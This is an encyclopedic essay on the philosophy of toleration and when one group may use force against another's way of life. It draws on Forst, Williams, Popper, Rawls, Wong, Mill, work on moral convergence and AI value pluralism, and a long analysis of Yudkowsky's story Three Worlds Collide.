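# Tolerating other value systems, and when one group may stop another's world by force

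## What toleration is and what the dispute is about

Toleration means leaving alone something that one objects to and could stop. It became a central idea of European political thought during the religious conflicts that followed the Reformation, when Catholics and Protestants had to decide whether they could live beside people whose faith they thought false and dangerous. The German philosopher Rainer Forst, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Toleration*, traces it much further back and beyond Europe, citing the Buddhist emperor Ashoka, who pursued a form of it in the third century BCE. The problem comes up wherever a group lives by a value system that its neighbours abhor. A value system here means what a person or group ultimately cares about, and how it ranks possible worlds.

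In a religious community of a few thousand people in a mountain valley, the elders might take girls out of school at twelve, pick husbands for them a few years later, and beat those who try to leave. The surrounding country's police could end this in a week, and most of its citizens would be glad if they did. The English philosopher Bernard Williams discusses groups roughly like this in "Toleration: An Impossible Virtue?", the opening essay of Heyd's collection *Toleration* (1996). As outsiders see it, he writes, the elders of such groups are "keeping the young and perhaps the women from enlightenment and liberation".

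The moral question is whether the country may send in its police. The answer depends on what the elders do, whom they do it to, and what effects a raid would have. There is also a strategic question, which is whether the valley and the country can live side by side if both expect that one of them will soon have a technology that gives it complete control over the other, and nobody knows which. This question is easiest to see if the two are about equally strong now.

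Whether force is justified and whether it is likely are separate questions. Someone may think the country has no right to touch the valley and still expect a war, because neither side dares to wait and find out who gets control, or may think a raid entirely justified and expect a long peace, because the valley is too well armed to attack. Williams describes a "Hobbesian equilibrium", after Thomas Hobbes, in which each group accepts the other because that is the best it can get. He calls it notoriously unstable, since parties who know that the balance of power may shift are likely to strike first. Forst has the same worry about what he calls the coexistence conception of toleration, a compromise between groups of roughly equal power, such as the Peace of Augsburg of 1555. Once power shifts, he thinks, the stronger group may no longer see a reason to be tolerant. The most extreme shift would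 be to a singleton, a world order with one highest decision-maker that no rival can challenge. Whether any technology could give one side a lead that large is an empirical question, separate from the ethics.

### The parts of toleration

Forst divides toleration into three components. The first is objection. The outsiders must believe that the valley's marriages are wrong or bad in some important way. The second is acceptance. They must also have positive reasons for putting up with the marriages that outweigh the objection in the circumstances. They might believe that a raid would hurt the girls more than it helped them, or, as *Liberal Tolerance for an Intolerant Age* (2024) argues, that nobody can trust the powerful to police the right people. Such reasons do not remove the objection. In *Between Domination and Justice*, Forst describes them as lying alongside it and tipping the balance.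 The third component, rejection, sets the limit of toleration at the point where the reasons against a practice become stronger than the reasons for accepting it.

So there are three regions: what one agrees with, what one thinks wrong but tolerable, and what one thinks intolerable. Forst adds that calling a practice intolerable still leaves open which means of intervention would be appropriate. A person can find the elders' conduct intolerable and still think that outsiders should go no further than broadcasts, sanctions or offers of asylum.

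Forst also holds that the concept cannot tell anyone where the limits fall. It needs reasons from elsewhere, and it is only as good as those reasons. (Some philosophers, Peter Balint and Chandran Kukathas among them, disagree and treat toleration as a value in its own right.)

Other attitudes, such as indifference and approval, can produce the same behaviour as toleration. A citizen might leave the valley alone because she doesn't care what happens there or because she admires its way of life. Williams's example is that if people said they were "tolerating" the gay couple next door, others would think them less than liberal, because the word implies that they still see something to object to.

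Someone who leaves the valley alone only because he has no police to send is enduring it, and Forst does not count that as toleration. But he and Williams agree that a powerless minority can be tolerant, if it would leave others alone once it had the power. By the same reasoning, Williams calls a group intolerant if it would like to drive others out, even when it can't. "Tolerant" therefore describes a disposition, which makes the strategic question harder, because a tolerant neighbour and a merely weak one may behave identically until the balance of power changes.

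Some objections also fail to qualify. John Horton, in another essay in Heyd's collection, considers a man with an intense prejudice against a racial group who keeps himself from discriminating against its members. His restraint is better than discrimination, but if tolerance were only restraint, he would become more tolerant as his hatred grew. Forst concludes that the man needs to lose his racism, and that asking him for tolerance treats a prejudice as though it were an ethical judgment. In the valley's case, toleration may be appropriate if the neighbours object to the forced marriages, but it is the wrong thing to ask of them if they despise the valley people's ancestry.

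### Williams's puzzle

Williams thought that toleration looked both necessary and impossible. It is necessary when groups disagree so deeply that the only alternative to living together is armed conflict, which would not settle the disagreement. But disagreements become that deep only when one group thinks the other "blasphemously, disastrously, obscenely wrong", and people who think so believe they have every reason to stop it. Milder disagreements do not require toleration, which is why Williams wrote that it "is required only for the intolerable".

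He did not think the puzzle was fatal. He started by separating the practice of toleration from the virtue. The practice is just one group putting up with another, and it can have many causes. After the European wars of religion, some people came to doubt that anyone could know which church was right, and others decided that God did not much mind how Christians worshipped. A sect may also hold back because it fears what would happen if its rival took over. None of these people has to see anything good in letting error flourish.

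The virtue is harder to explain, because it does seem to require that. Williams's answer is that the tolerant person values the autonomy of the people who hold the wrong belief, their freedom to make their own lives and determine their own convictions. She sees no value in the survival of the belief itself. She therefore faces a familiar conflict between two goods rather than a contradiction.

Williams admits that this solution relies on autonomy, which is itself a disputed value. The people a liberal most needs to tolerate are the least likely to share it, so the liberal has given them no reason to be tolerant in return. In the valley, an appeal to autonomy could protect the elders' freedom to bring up children in their faith or the girls' freedom to choose another life, but it can't fully protect both. Williams lists education among the intractable questions for this reason.

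David Heyd, the collection's editor, describes the virtue of toleration as a shift of attention from the belief to the person who holds it, like switching between the two ways of seeing a duck-rabbit drawing. The objections to the belief remain valid, but the tolerant person sets them aside. Heyd allows that for murder and other grave harms, attention should return to the act. This account explains well how one neighbour tolerates another, but it helps less with the valley, where outsiders must first decide whether to look at the elder or the girl.

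Williams put more trust in the practice of toleration than in the virtue. He expected the practice to rest on scepticism towards fanatics, knowledge of the evils that intolerance brings, and enough power to remind extreme groups that they will have to settle for coexistence. If one side may soon hold all the power, only that side can give the others this reminder.

### Popper's paradox and Rawls's answer

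Even people who accept toleration may doubt that it can extend to those who reject it. Karl Popper, an Austrian philosopher who had escaped the Nazis, called this difficulty the paradox of tolerance in a note to *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He argued that unlimited tolerance defeats itself because it has to include the intolerant. If the tolerant will not defend their society against them, the intolerant will destroy both the tolerant and tolerance itself.

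Popper did not want to suppress every intolerant philosophy, and certainly not those that rational argument could counter. But he claimed a right to suppress them, "if necessary even by force", because their followers may refuse all argument and answer it with fists or pistols. Mounk, in *Yes, You Do Have to Tolerate the Intolerant*, maintains that Popper did not advocate censorship. That claim fits the opening of Popper's note better than its end, where he sets a much lower threshold for suppression than violence. He puts any movement that preaches intolerance outside the law and wants to make incitement to intolerance a crime, as incitement to murder is.

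The argument also depends on the prediction that intolerant groups will destroy tolerant societies. They can do so only if they are strong enough, and many are not. John Rawls, the American political philosopher, made this point central to his answer in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), in passages that Peter Godfrey-Smith quotes in *Expression, Tolerance, and Autonomy*. Rawls grants that an intolerant sect cannot complain if others deny it equal liberty, since people can complain only about violations of principles they themselves acknowledge. But it does not follow that others may suppress the sect, because denying anyone equal liberty requires a sufficient reason, and the sect's inability to complain isn't one. The tolerant have such a reason when they "sincerely and with reason believe" that their own security and the institutions of liberty are in danger.

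By this test, the country has no case against the valley as long as the valley keeps to itself, because its elders don't threaten anyone's constitution. But the test covers only the safety of the people doing the tolerating, so it leaves out the girls, who are not among them.

The dispute is also about who decides that a group is intolerant. Forst thinks the slogan "no toleration of the intolerant" is potentially dangerous because people who call others intolerant are often one-sided themselves. John Locke's *A Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689), a classic defence of toleration, excluded atheists and, in effect, Catholics. The critic Stanley Fish goes further, arguing that if every limit is itself an arbitrary act of intolerance, toleration ends as soon as it begins. Forst replies that Fish confuses rejecting toleration as a norm with refusing to tolerate people who reject that norm.

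That reply works only if someone can draw the limit non-arbitrarily. Forst proposes that rules binding on everyone need reasons that all of them could accept as free and equal persons, and that views that violate this principle lie beyond the limit. Rossi (2012), in *Can Tolerance Be Grounded in Equal Respect?*, objects that such accounts defeat themselves because they cannot specify the limit and still treat all conceptions of the good equally. This objection has some force against anyone who claims to be neutral, but less against someone who admits to taking a side and gives reasons for it.

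### Levels of tolerance

Godfrey-Smith reads Popper and Rawls as treating intolerance of the intolerant as a compromise, a failure of tolerance excused by necessity. He thinks it need not be a compromise. He and Ben Kerr developed a scheme of levels, which they wrote up around the time of the 2017 far-right demonstrations in Charlottesville and published in 2019. He has since extended the scheme to free speech.

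Their definition is simpler than Forst's. Tolerance is non-interference, and interference is an attempt to coerce or constrain people, such as by hurting them, threatening them or using the law against them. Civil argument doesn't count as interference, while hostile speech and economic pressure are borderline. Because the definition classifies conduct regardless of attitude, someone who doesn't care also counts as tolerant.

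| Level | What a person decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Base | How to act where every option leaves other people's choices alone | An adult chooses a consenting partner |
| First order | Whether to interfere with base-level choices | A neighbour harasses the couple or lets them be |
| Second order | Whether to interfere with first-order policies | The state forbids the harassment or permits it |
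| Third order | Whether to interfere with second-order policies | Someone confronts a friend who lets harassment pass, or says nothing |

Liberal societies tend to combine first-order tolerance with second-order intolerance. They let adults choose their partners, and they stop people who try to prevent it. This is consistent, though using the single word "tolerance" for both levels makes it look like a contradiction. The state leaves one person's conduct alone and interferes with another person's interference. It would be inconsistent to interfere with others for following a policy that one follows oneself at the level below. Godfrey-Smith and Kerr call this behaviorally contradictory, and their example is a homophobe who is intolerant of homophobes.

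Godfrey-Smith acknowledges that distinguishing the levels shows only that the combination is consistent. What justifies it depends on why one tolerates private conduct. If policies at the upper levels exist only to secure goods at the base, such as freedom in private life, then they may interfere with nearly everything that threatens those goods, and the position quickly becomes very intolerant higher up. If one tolerates private conduct out of respect for freely made choices, then stopping people from interfering with others conflicts with that respect, because the decision to interfere is a freely made choice too. On that view, Popper's compromise does compromise the principle behind toleration. Godfrey-Smith avoids this problem in the case of speech by relying on a narrower freedom, that of making up one's own mind about what to believe, which does not cover a protester's decision to shut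 down a lecture.

Elders who beat runaways are interfering with other people, so their conduct is not base-level, and a country that stops them is second-order intolerant without inconsistency. If every member were an adult who had joined freely and could leave, the same austere life would be base-level, and the raid would be first-order intolerance. Instead of denying the coercion, the elders would do better to claim for the valley what Godfrey-Smith, writing about universities, calls academic autonomy: outsiders should leave alone both what members say and how members police and punish one another. Scholars make this claim for their own profession, and it does not sound absurd. But scholars choose their profession, and the distinction between levels cannot settle how far a group's own sphere extends over members who never chose to join.

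### Victims, outcomes and moral truth

People who agree on all of this may still disagree about the valley because of broader questions in moral philosophy. They may disagree about who is a moral patient, meaning a being whose treatment matters for its own sake. There is a victim to rescue only if the being harmed is a moral patient. The girls are moral patients if anyone is, but people dispute whether minds simulated on a computer are.

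They may also differ over how to judge the raid. Consequentialism is the view that an act is right or wrong only because of its consequences. A consequentialist who tolerates the valley must believe that intervening would be worse than staying out, and she should change her mind if the facts change. Someone who thinks the community has a right to run its own affairs may oppose the raid even when it would do more good than harm.

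They may also disagree about whether there is a truth of the matter. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks, and antirealism denies this. The political philosopher Rebecca Lowe is a realist at least about freedom, and she argues that every liberal theory must treat it as objectively valuable. Her liberalism is therefore one of "many things go", not "anything goes", and it excludes a life spent enslaving others. She does not infer that liberals may suppress everything it excludes. She thinks a free society has to leave people room to support, and even to do, illiberal things, and that its members should ask when intervening is permissible and when it is obligatory. An antirealist can abhor the valley as much as a realist does and send the same police, but cannot claim that the elders have missed a truth that holds whatever anyone thinks. Philosophers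 disagree about whether that should make the antirealist slower to act.

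## Whether moral disagreement is itself a reason to tolerate

Many people feel that if there is no moral truth for the elders to have missed, the country has less business interfering with them.

### From relativism to tolerance

The best-known argument for this starts from moral relativism, the view that moral claims are true or justified only by the standards of some society. Written out, it goes roughly like this:

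1. Societies live by conflicting moral codes.
2. No single code is the true or most justified one.
3. So when outsiders call the valley's marriages wrong, they are right only by the standards of their own code.
4. So it is wrong for outsiders to interfere with the valley.

In *Moral relativism* (1998), the American philosopher David Wong distinguishes two claims, either of which a person can hold without the other. Meta-ethical relativism is the claim that no morality is the single true or most justified one. Normative relativism is the claim that it is wrong to judge or interfere with people who have adopted a different morality.

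Disagreement alone does not show that there is no true moral code. People disagreed for centuries about what causes cholera, and some of them were wrong. The disagreement may also be shallower than it looks. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* reports the criticism that surface differences between cultures often hide shared values. If the elders marry girls off young because they believe unmarried women will starve, they may differ from the country more about economics than morals.

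But suppose that no code is the true one. In *Morality* (1972), Williams called relativism "the anthropologist's heresy" and attacked the last step of the argument. The conclusion is that no one may interfere, whatever their own society's code. That is a non-relative moral rule, but the argument starts from the premise that there are none. If the country's code requires it to rescue mistreated children, a consistent relativist has to say that rescuing them is right by the country's standards.

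A relativist could claim only that tolerance is right relative to some societies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* points out that relativism would then leave open whether tolerance is right in any given society, and it might be wrong in some. The relativist could instead treat tolerance as the one objective moral truth, but then she would have to explain why tolerance is objectively right and a ban on beating children is not.

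It is also unclear whose standards count. Normative relativism protects people who have adopted a morality. A girl who runs away from the valley has lived there without adopting its code, and no one can tell which code applies to her from the fact that codes differ.

Williams did accept one kind of relativism, the "relativism of distance." He thought it inappropriate to call an outlook just or unjust if it could never be a real option for us, as a medieval samurai's could not. This gives little guidance about force, because even people who live nearby can have a way of life that is not a real option for a country's citizens.

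Relativists may still be more tolerant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions some evidence that they are, and the philosopher Jesse Prinz counts this tolerance in relativism's favour. But it is an advantage only where tolerance is good, and in the valley people are arguing about whether it is.

### Force that its target could accept

Wong proposed a weaker argument in *Moral Relativity* (1984), which avoids Williams's objection because it openly starts from a moral premise. This premise, which he called the justification principle, is roughly that we should not interfere with people unless we could justify the interference to them if they were rational and well informed. If relativism is true, the principle rules out interference in more cases. Suppose one society values free speech and another restricts its press for the good of the community. The first may have no argument that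 would persuade the second, since logic and facts alone would not be enough. On this argument, it should then not interfere.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether this position is stable. Wong took the principle from Kant, who rejected relativism, and someone who gives up Kant's view of morality may also lose the reason to accept the principle. Wong thought other grounds might support it. Even so, the argument gives a reason for tolerance only to people in societies that accept the principle.

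Applying the principle to the valley reveals more problems. It does rightly require outsiders to look for factual mistakes first. If the elders beat runaways because they think the city will enslave them, accurate information might be enough to justify a rescue to the elders. But if the elders knew every relevant fact and still put obedience above the girls' wishes, the principle would forbid the rescue. The more alien a group's values are, the fewer reasons it could accept and the more protection it gets. The principle would protect even a sect of sadists, as long as they had no relevant false beliefs.

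The principle would even forbid resisting a conqueror whose values gave him no reason to stop. To avoid that, it needs an exception for people who are themselves interfering with others unjustifiably. But the elders may then lose their protection, because they probably could not justify the beatings to the girls. So the principle protects the valley only if the elders owe the girls no justification, and anyone who thinks people owe one another justifications will find that hard to believe.

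In later work (2006), Wong argued for what he calls accommodation. He thinks serious moral disagreement is inevitable, so any adequate morality will include a commitment to peaceful, non-coercive relations with people one disagrees with. It should also include a willingness to learn from them and to compromise. This is a better argument, but it depends little on relativism. It rests on Wong's claim that every adequate morality must promote social cooperation, which is a universal constraint.

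### The chance of being wrong

Wong also describes what he calls moral ambivalence, in which someone disagrees with another person but sees that the other is being reasonable, and becomes less sure of being uniquely right. Even someone who isn't a relativist can take that doubt as a reason for restraint. John Stuart Mill took a similar doubt much further in *On Liberty* (1859), arguing that people who silence an opinion assume their own infallibility. Mill thought there was a truth to find, but he worried that people with the power to suppress an opinion might have missed it, as many sincere and intelligent people had before them. One of his examples was the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, whom he admired greatly and who persecuted the Christians.

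Mill accepted the obvious reply that governments have to act on their best judgment, even though it may be mistaken. But he thought people are entitled to rely on an opinion only if others have been free to attack it. His argument is therefore strongest against censorship, which removes the means of discovering that one is wrong. It is weaker against stopping a beating, since the police can do that and still leave the elders free to defend the practice in print. Mill also accepted force to prevent harm to others, so he did not rely on fallibility alone to decide what to tolerate.

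How much caution does fallibility call for? Let *p* be the probability that the valley contains victims whom a raid would help, *B* the net good that the raid would do in that case, and *C* the net harm it would do otherwise. Someone who judges by expected consequences should favour the raid only if

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*).

If a mistaken raid would do four times as much harm as a justified one would do good, a country should raid only if it is more than 80% sure that the raid is justified. A country that is 60% sure should hold back and find out more. A country that is 99% sure has no reason to wait based on this calculation, but it may have others, such as respect for the valley's self-government.

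After a few girls have escaped and described their lives, outsiders may have little doubt that the valley has victims. Their remaining doubt is mostly about whether soldiers and police would make things better. With beings who might not be moral patients at all, doubt about whether there are victims could last much longer.

The possibility of error also counts against doing nothing. A country that leaves the valley alone may be wrong to do so, and if it waits until next month to send the police, it will be too late for a girl whose wedding is next week. The possibility of error is a reason to delay only when mistaken interference would be worse, or harder to undo, than mistaken restraint.

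### Values that argument cannot change

Mill hoped that free discussion would correct mistakes over time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, has written extensively about cases where the other side has made no mistake. His parable *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* is about a species that cares only about sorting pebbles into heaps of the correct sizes, which turn out to be prime numbers. A heap of 19 is correct by the Pebblesorters' standard and a heap of 38 is not, and they can be right about that without giving humans any reason to sort pebbles.

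Yudkowsky applies the same idea to the Babyeaters, an alien species in his story "Three Worlds Collide" that eats most of its own children and considers this good. In a 2010 discussion on the web forum LessWrong, *Strong moral realism, meta-ethics and pseudo-questions*, he wrote that humans and Babyeaters are talking about different things, not disagreeing about morality, so a computer that translates both species' words as "morality" has made an error. With the translation fixed, the two species would agree about what is moral and what is babyeating, but each would go on caring about its own subject. On this view, no argument could show the Babyeaters that they were wrong about morality, because their judgments were never about morality.

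Yudkowsky does not conclude that humans must stand aside. One participant asked why humans should do what they prefer rather than what Babyeaters prefer, and thought the only honest answer was "because that's what we prefer". Yudkowsky disagreed, replying that the reason to save the children is that children should live and be happy, and that this reason includes nothing about humans or their preferences. In his view, eating babies would still be wrong if humans came to want to do it. He therefore denies being a relativist, though he accepts that humans find the reason compelling only because of how their minds work.

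Several participants thought this was still relativism, since Yudkowsky had picked one standard from all the possible ones by looking at what humans care about. They also worried that if a group may act on its own values against others who don't share them, human cultures could use the same reasoning to impose their values on one another by force. Another participant parodied Yudkowsky's position by replacing the Babyeaters with Spaniards. In the parody, morality is about protecting freedom, so the Spaniards, who want to restrict it, aren't wrong about morality and must be talking about "familydutyhonoring" instead.

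The parody exposes a gap, because Yudkowsky needs some way to tell whether two groups are talking about different subjects or disagreeing about the same one. He appears to think that nearly all humans share one deep standard. If so, the elders and the country disagree about a single question and at least one side is mistaken, which is a reason to try argument before force. That reason wouldn't apply to the Babyeaters, who don't share the standard. By contrast, Wong's justification principle would give the Babyeaters the strongest protection of all.

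In another LessWrong discussion, *what do the baby eaters tell us about ethics*, participants argue over whether an antirealist has any grounds to interfere. One commenter, who is not a moral realist, says he can't dispute other people's morals, however foreign he finds them, provided those people leave him alone. His opponent agrees that there are no universal values, but replies that humans have their own values and that it may be right by those values to stop the Babyeaters.

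The opponent seems to have the better argument. The lack of a universal standard prevents an antirealist from disputing a morality only if disputing one requires such a standard. The exception for being left alone also expresses a value, and an antirealist who can act on that value can also act on a concern for children. The exception doesn't cover people whom the group mistreats at home, and neither does Rawls's test of whether a sect endangers the people tolerating it.

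The commenter also argues on practical grounds that because customs drift apart in any large society, a species that rushed to stamp out whatever it found abhorrent would be constantly at war with itself, or would need a central authority to weed out deviants. His opponent replies that imposing norms also helps them spread, and that humans have survived a long history of wars over religion and ideology. The commenter says that in those wars, religion and ideology mostly disguised economic and other interests. The question is empirical, and neither offers enough evidence to answer it.

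Someone else in the discussion argues that civilisations threatened with forced reform would be justified in fighting back with everything they had, and that they would all do better to deal with one another only by consent. An antirealist can readily accept this argument, but it appeals less to a civilisation that expects to win easily.

### Whether reflection would bring agreement

Everyone in these exchanges assumes that the Babyeaters will not change their minds. Whether humans with different values would eventually agree is more controversial, and the answer affects how much is at stake when one group gains control. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill mention that a surprising number of their early readers thought even a global dictatorship could turn out well. These readers believed that under good conditions the dictator would work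 out what is truly valuable and then pursue it.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is unlikely. It would be a safe bet only if most people with power converged on an accurate view of what makes the future good and were motivated to act on it. People today agree that health, wealth and autonomy are good, but these are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter can both support a new hospital. With much more advanced technology, the first might aim for a state of undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences, which could look worthless to the second.

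Pressure to conform can also produce agreement. The Mormon church practised polygamy until the US federal government pressed it hard to stop. In 1890 its president, Wilford Woodruff, announced a revelation against new plural marriages, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. But if pressure can change what people sincerely believe, the valley's later approval of a reform would be weak evidence that the state was justified in pressing for it, since people there might have come to approve of a bad reform too.

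Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people have done very little moral reflection so far. They picture reflection as at least partly a random walk through a space of moral views. Two people who start at the same spot and each walk ten metres will still be close together, whichever way they go, but after a hundred miles they may be very far apart. In the simplest version, where each walker takes independent steps of typical size *s* with no preferred direction, the typical distance between two walkers after *n* steps is about *s*√(2*n*), which keeps growing. If something pulled both walkers towards the same place at every step, the distance would level off instead. Much of the dispute about convergence is over whether reflection has such a pull.

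If moral realism is true, the moral truth might bring people to agree. But the Forethought essay warns that the true morality could be so far from what people want that they would learn it and not care. If believing a moral truth does motivate people, they might avoid learning it, as some people avoid hearing how much they ought to give to charity.

The essay's main argument under antirealism is about free parameters, the many settings of a moral view that consistency and factual knowledge leave open. Two people who both become classical utilitarians, and so hold that only total pleasure minus suffering matters, would still have to agree on which experiences are best, including kinds nobody has had yet, and which brains or other physical structures produce them most efficiently. Reflection has free parameters too, such as how much weight to give intuitions relative to simplicity, or how far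 from their original views people are willing to end up. It would be surprising if people who started in different places and reflected in different ways chose the same settings.

This argument is persuasive, but only about a narrow question. Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether people would agree on how to achieve most of the value the future could hold, which requires very exact agreement. Tolerating a neighbour requires much less. People who could never agree on the best use of a galaxy might all come to think that elders shouldn't beat runaway girls. So one can accept the whole argument and still expect the dispute over the valley to end in agreement.

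Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, go further and recommend dropping the assumption of convergence. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, though they write in their own names. They think much of the work on aligning AI with human values relies on an "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the idea that rational agents with enough time, information and freedom from bias would agree on one ethics. Their main example is coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that a powerful AI do what people would agree they wanted if they knew more and had reflected longer. Leibo and his colleagues compare the axiom to Euclid's parallel postulate, which geometers can replace to get a different but consistent geometry.

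Their alternative borrows an image from the American philosopher Richard Rorty, who likened moral progress to sewing a large, many-coloured quilt. Communities with lasting differences do not have to agree on values before they can live together, because they have courts, legislatures, property rules and habits of compromise. When a religious baker refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding, a society needs a workable way to handle the clash, and it can have one even if the baker and the couple never persuade each other. For AI, this means building systems that fit the norms of the community they are working in, and asking "How can we live together?" instead of how to align AI with human values.

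Leibo and colleagues cite research suggesting that some moral disagreements persist despite more education, information and time to think. This is a good reason to plan for disagreement now, but it is weaker evidence about what people would conclude after ideal reflection, which nobody has observed. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that present agreement is weak evidence that people would agree in the end. If they are right, present disagreement is also fairly weak evidence that people never would.

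Leibo and colleagues deny that "anything goes" in the quilt. They allow for widely shared condemnations of extreme acts such as war crimes, which they defend as practical rules for protecting pluralism rather than as timeless truths. They also count coercion among the things that hold a society together, and one of their examples is the federal enforcement of school desegregation in the United States, which overrode local communities' norms. Most people now think this was right, but a preference for managed coexistence does not explain why it was right or settle whether the valley's elders are more like the baker or the segregationists.

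### The premises that each conclusion needs

Predicting that the elders and the country would never agree, however long they reflected, tells us what they would believe but doesn't settle what either may do to the other. Concluding that they should tolerate each other requires a further premise. It could be a moral one, such as Wong's justification principle or the claim that the valley's self-government matters more than what a raid would achieve. It could also be prudential, for example that a fight would harm the country more than it could help it.

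To justify conquest, the country would also have to claim that its values entitle it to decide how the valley lives, and that doing so is worth the harm of taking over. Justifying a rescue requires a narrower premise, that the valley has victims whom outsiders may protect by force. Someone could accept this premise and still think the country has no right to govern the valley afterward.

Lasting disagreement raises the stakes. If each side thinks most of what matters would be lost under the other's rule, it has more reason to try to win, but also more to gain from a settlement that guarantees it a share.

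Believing that moral views will eventually converge also doesn't settle whether to tolerate disagreement now. Someone who expects the elders to change their minds may be content to wait, or may send the police now because they are confident the elders will later be grateful.

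## Whether different values or only victims justify force

Yudkowsky wrote the Babyeater story, *Three Worlds Collide* (2009), to illustrate some points about the nature of morality. It is also a good test of what justifies force, because the humans in it are stronger than the Babyeaters but much weaker than a third species. That species can use any rule the humans apply to the Babyeaters against the humans themselves.

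### What the Babyeaters do

In the first instalment, *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, a human ship travels through a wormhole to the site of a recent nova and meets a vessel crewed by crystalline, insect-like creatures. The aliens send over a huge archive of their civilisation, which shows adults chasing their own children and swallowing them. The children are older than the name "Babyeaters" suggests. They have full-sized brains and can talk, and they protest and scream as the adults catch them. A parent may have a hundred children, of whom one survives. The others take days to die in their parents' stomachs.

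The ship's psychologist works out how this came about. The Babyeaters' ancestors took up farming when they were about as clever as chimpanzees, and each tribe kept its young together in a pen. Every adult gained by adding children to the pen, but the tribe could never feed them all. It did better if it killed most and looked after the rest, so tribes began to punish parents who hid a child or were lenient with their own. The emotions behind this rule later became the basis for the rest of Babyeater morality, including honour and friendship. Their word for "good" literally means eating children, and their symbol for "wrong" is also their symbol for mercy.

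Once they had the technology, the Babyeaters could have limited themselves to one child each, but they decided against it. They love their children and think overcoming this love is the noblest sacrifice. They have also abolished war, but only after a final war in which those who accepted the scientific method killed everyone who didn't.

One of the officers wonders whether the humans could convince the Babyeaters that they are wrong. The Ship's Confessor, who watches over the crew's sanity, doubts that it works that way. The psychologist adds that success might be worse than failure, because the Babyeaters have no concept of forgiveness and would hunt themselves to extinction if they came to believe they had done something this terrible. A few of the Babyeaters' own science fiction stories are about monsters who don't eat their children and have to be exterminated.

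Some readers doubted that such a species could evolve, since parents who fed only their own young would do better. Yudkowsky admitted in the comments that he needed baby-eating aliens and worked out their evolution afterwards. Their objection would be serious if he were predicting what aliens exist, but it matters much less to what people could justifiably do if they met such a species.

### What the humans plan and what the Superhappies offer

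The humans quickly reject the two simplest options, leaving the Babyeaters alone and exterminating them. In *The Super Happy People*, the third instalment, their commander, Akon, explains that the humans want to respect the Babyeaters' choices and nature as a species. But he can't accept leaving them alone, because the children don't share those choices and are "unwilling victims".

By the fifth instalment, *Three Worlds Decide*, the crew plans to alter the children's minds so that they don't grow up wanting to eat their own young, and to sterilise the adults. They would imprison any adults who would not surrender and whom they could not sterilise. If that cost too much, they would kill most of them and keep enough in prison to pass their culture on to the children.

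The humans lack the biotechnology for this and hope to get it from a third species, the Superhappies, who have also come to look at the nova. The Superhappies share one another's feelings and want to abolish pain wherever they find it. The crew estimates that they think fifteen to thirty times as fast as humans. The Superhappies propose instead that all three species change their values and compensate one another for the changes.

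| Species | What it would have to change | What it would get in return |
|---|---|---|
| Babyeaters | Eat children only before they become sentient; give up bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles | Two neighbouring species that also eat their young |
| Humans | Give up bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles; have extra infants and eat most of them before they become sentient | An end to the Babyeater children's suffering; Superhappies who make art and have a sense of humour |
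| Superhappies | Learn to enjoy more complex pleasures; have extra infants and eat most of them before they become sentient | Two neighbouring species that no longer feel bodily pain |

The Superhappies expect the Babyeaters to refuse and intend to force them to accept. Akon points out that the Superhappies are still offering the Babyeaters more than the humans were going to, since the humans had not thought about compensation at all. He suspects that the Superhappies would have proposed the same terms if they had been the weaker side, and he tells them he is inclined to accept. The Superhappies then destroy the Babyeater ship, which had seen the humans first and held its fire, to make it easier to reach the children.

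### The two endings

The ship's engineer has found that any ship with a medium-sized drive can blow up a star, which would destroy the wormholes connected to it. If the crew blew up the star where they were, they would die but humanity would be safe. The Superhappies also couldn't reach the Babyeaters, so the children would go on dying indefinitely. Yudkowsky stopped the story there and announced that he had written two endings. The second would become the "True Ending" only if a reader thought of it before he posted the first.

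In the "Normal Ending", which he posted on 4 February 2009, humanity accepts the bargain and no star explodes. Those who die are likely to be Babyeaters who resist, and perhaps humans who would rather die than change. Everyone else becomes, in Akon's words, "something less than human", though he adds that it would not be all that much less.

In the True Ending, the Confessor drugs Akon before he can keep his word. To keep the rest of humanity as it is, the crew flies back to Huygens, the colony between the nova and Earth, and blows up its sun. This is a better place to cut the route, because the Superhappies can still reach the Babyeaters but can no longer reach Earth. About fifteen billion people live in the Huygens system, and billions of them die. The crew gives them less than four hours' warning, which the president says is too little time to evacuate even a tenth of the planet's children.

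Readers disagreed about which ending was better. All The Tropes' *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis*, a fan wiki page, reports that one of the most common reactions was to prefer the Normal Ending. It describes this as a failure of the story, because Yudkowsky meant the other ending to be more compelling. Some readers of the fifth instalment could find no better solution than the Superhappies' proposal. Others thought that people care far more about remaining who they are than about total utility, and that some art and jokes would not make up for losing that.

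But this split is weak evidence about whether readers thought the Superhappies had a right to change humans. Someone could think they had no such right and still prefer the Normal Ending, because the only way to stop the Superhappies kills billions of innocent people.

### Why the rule applies to humans too

The science fiction writer Peter Watts recommended the story in a blog post, *In Praise of Baby-Eating*, while Yudkowsky was still posting it. He calls the Babyeaters' civilisation "peaceful, scientific, and undeniably moral", and says that the crew has surprising trouble explaining why eating babies is wrong. This becomes a practical problem when the Superhappies arrive, because the humans need a reason for changing the Babyeaters that the Superhappies can't also give for changing humans.

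Suppose the humans' rule is that a group may remake another by force whenever the result would be better by its own values. If each of the three species would like the other two to be more like itself, the rule permits six interventions, one by each species against each of the others. They can't all succeed, and the rule gives no way to choose among them except by strength, so it would protect humans only until they met a stronger group.

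A narrower rule would let a group use force only to protect individuals whom the other group is harming against their will. This would permit a rescue of the Babyeater children, but not a Babyeater attack on humans for sparing their own children. It doesn't clearly rule out force by the Superhappies, because human children also suffer pain and humiliation without being asked for their consent.

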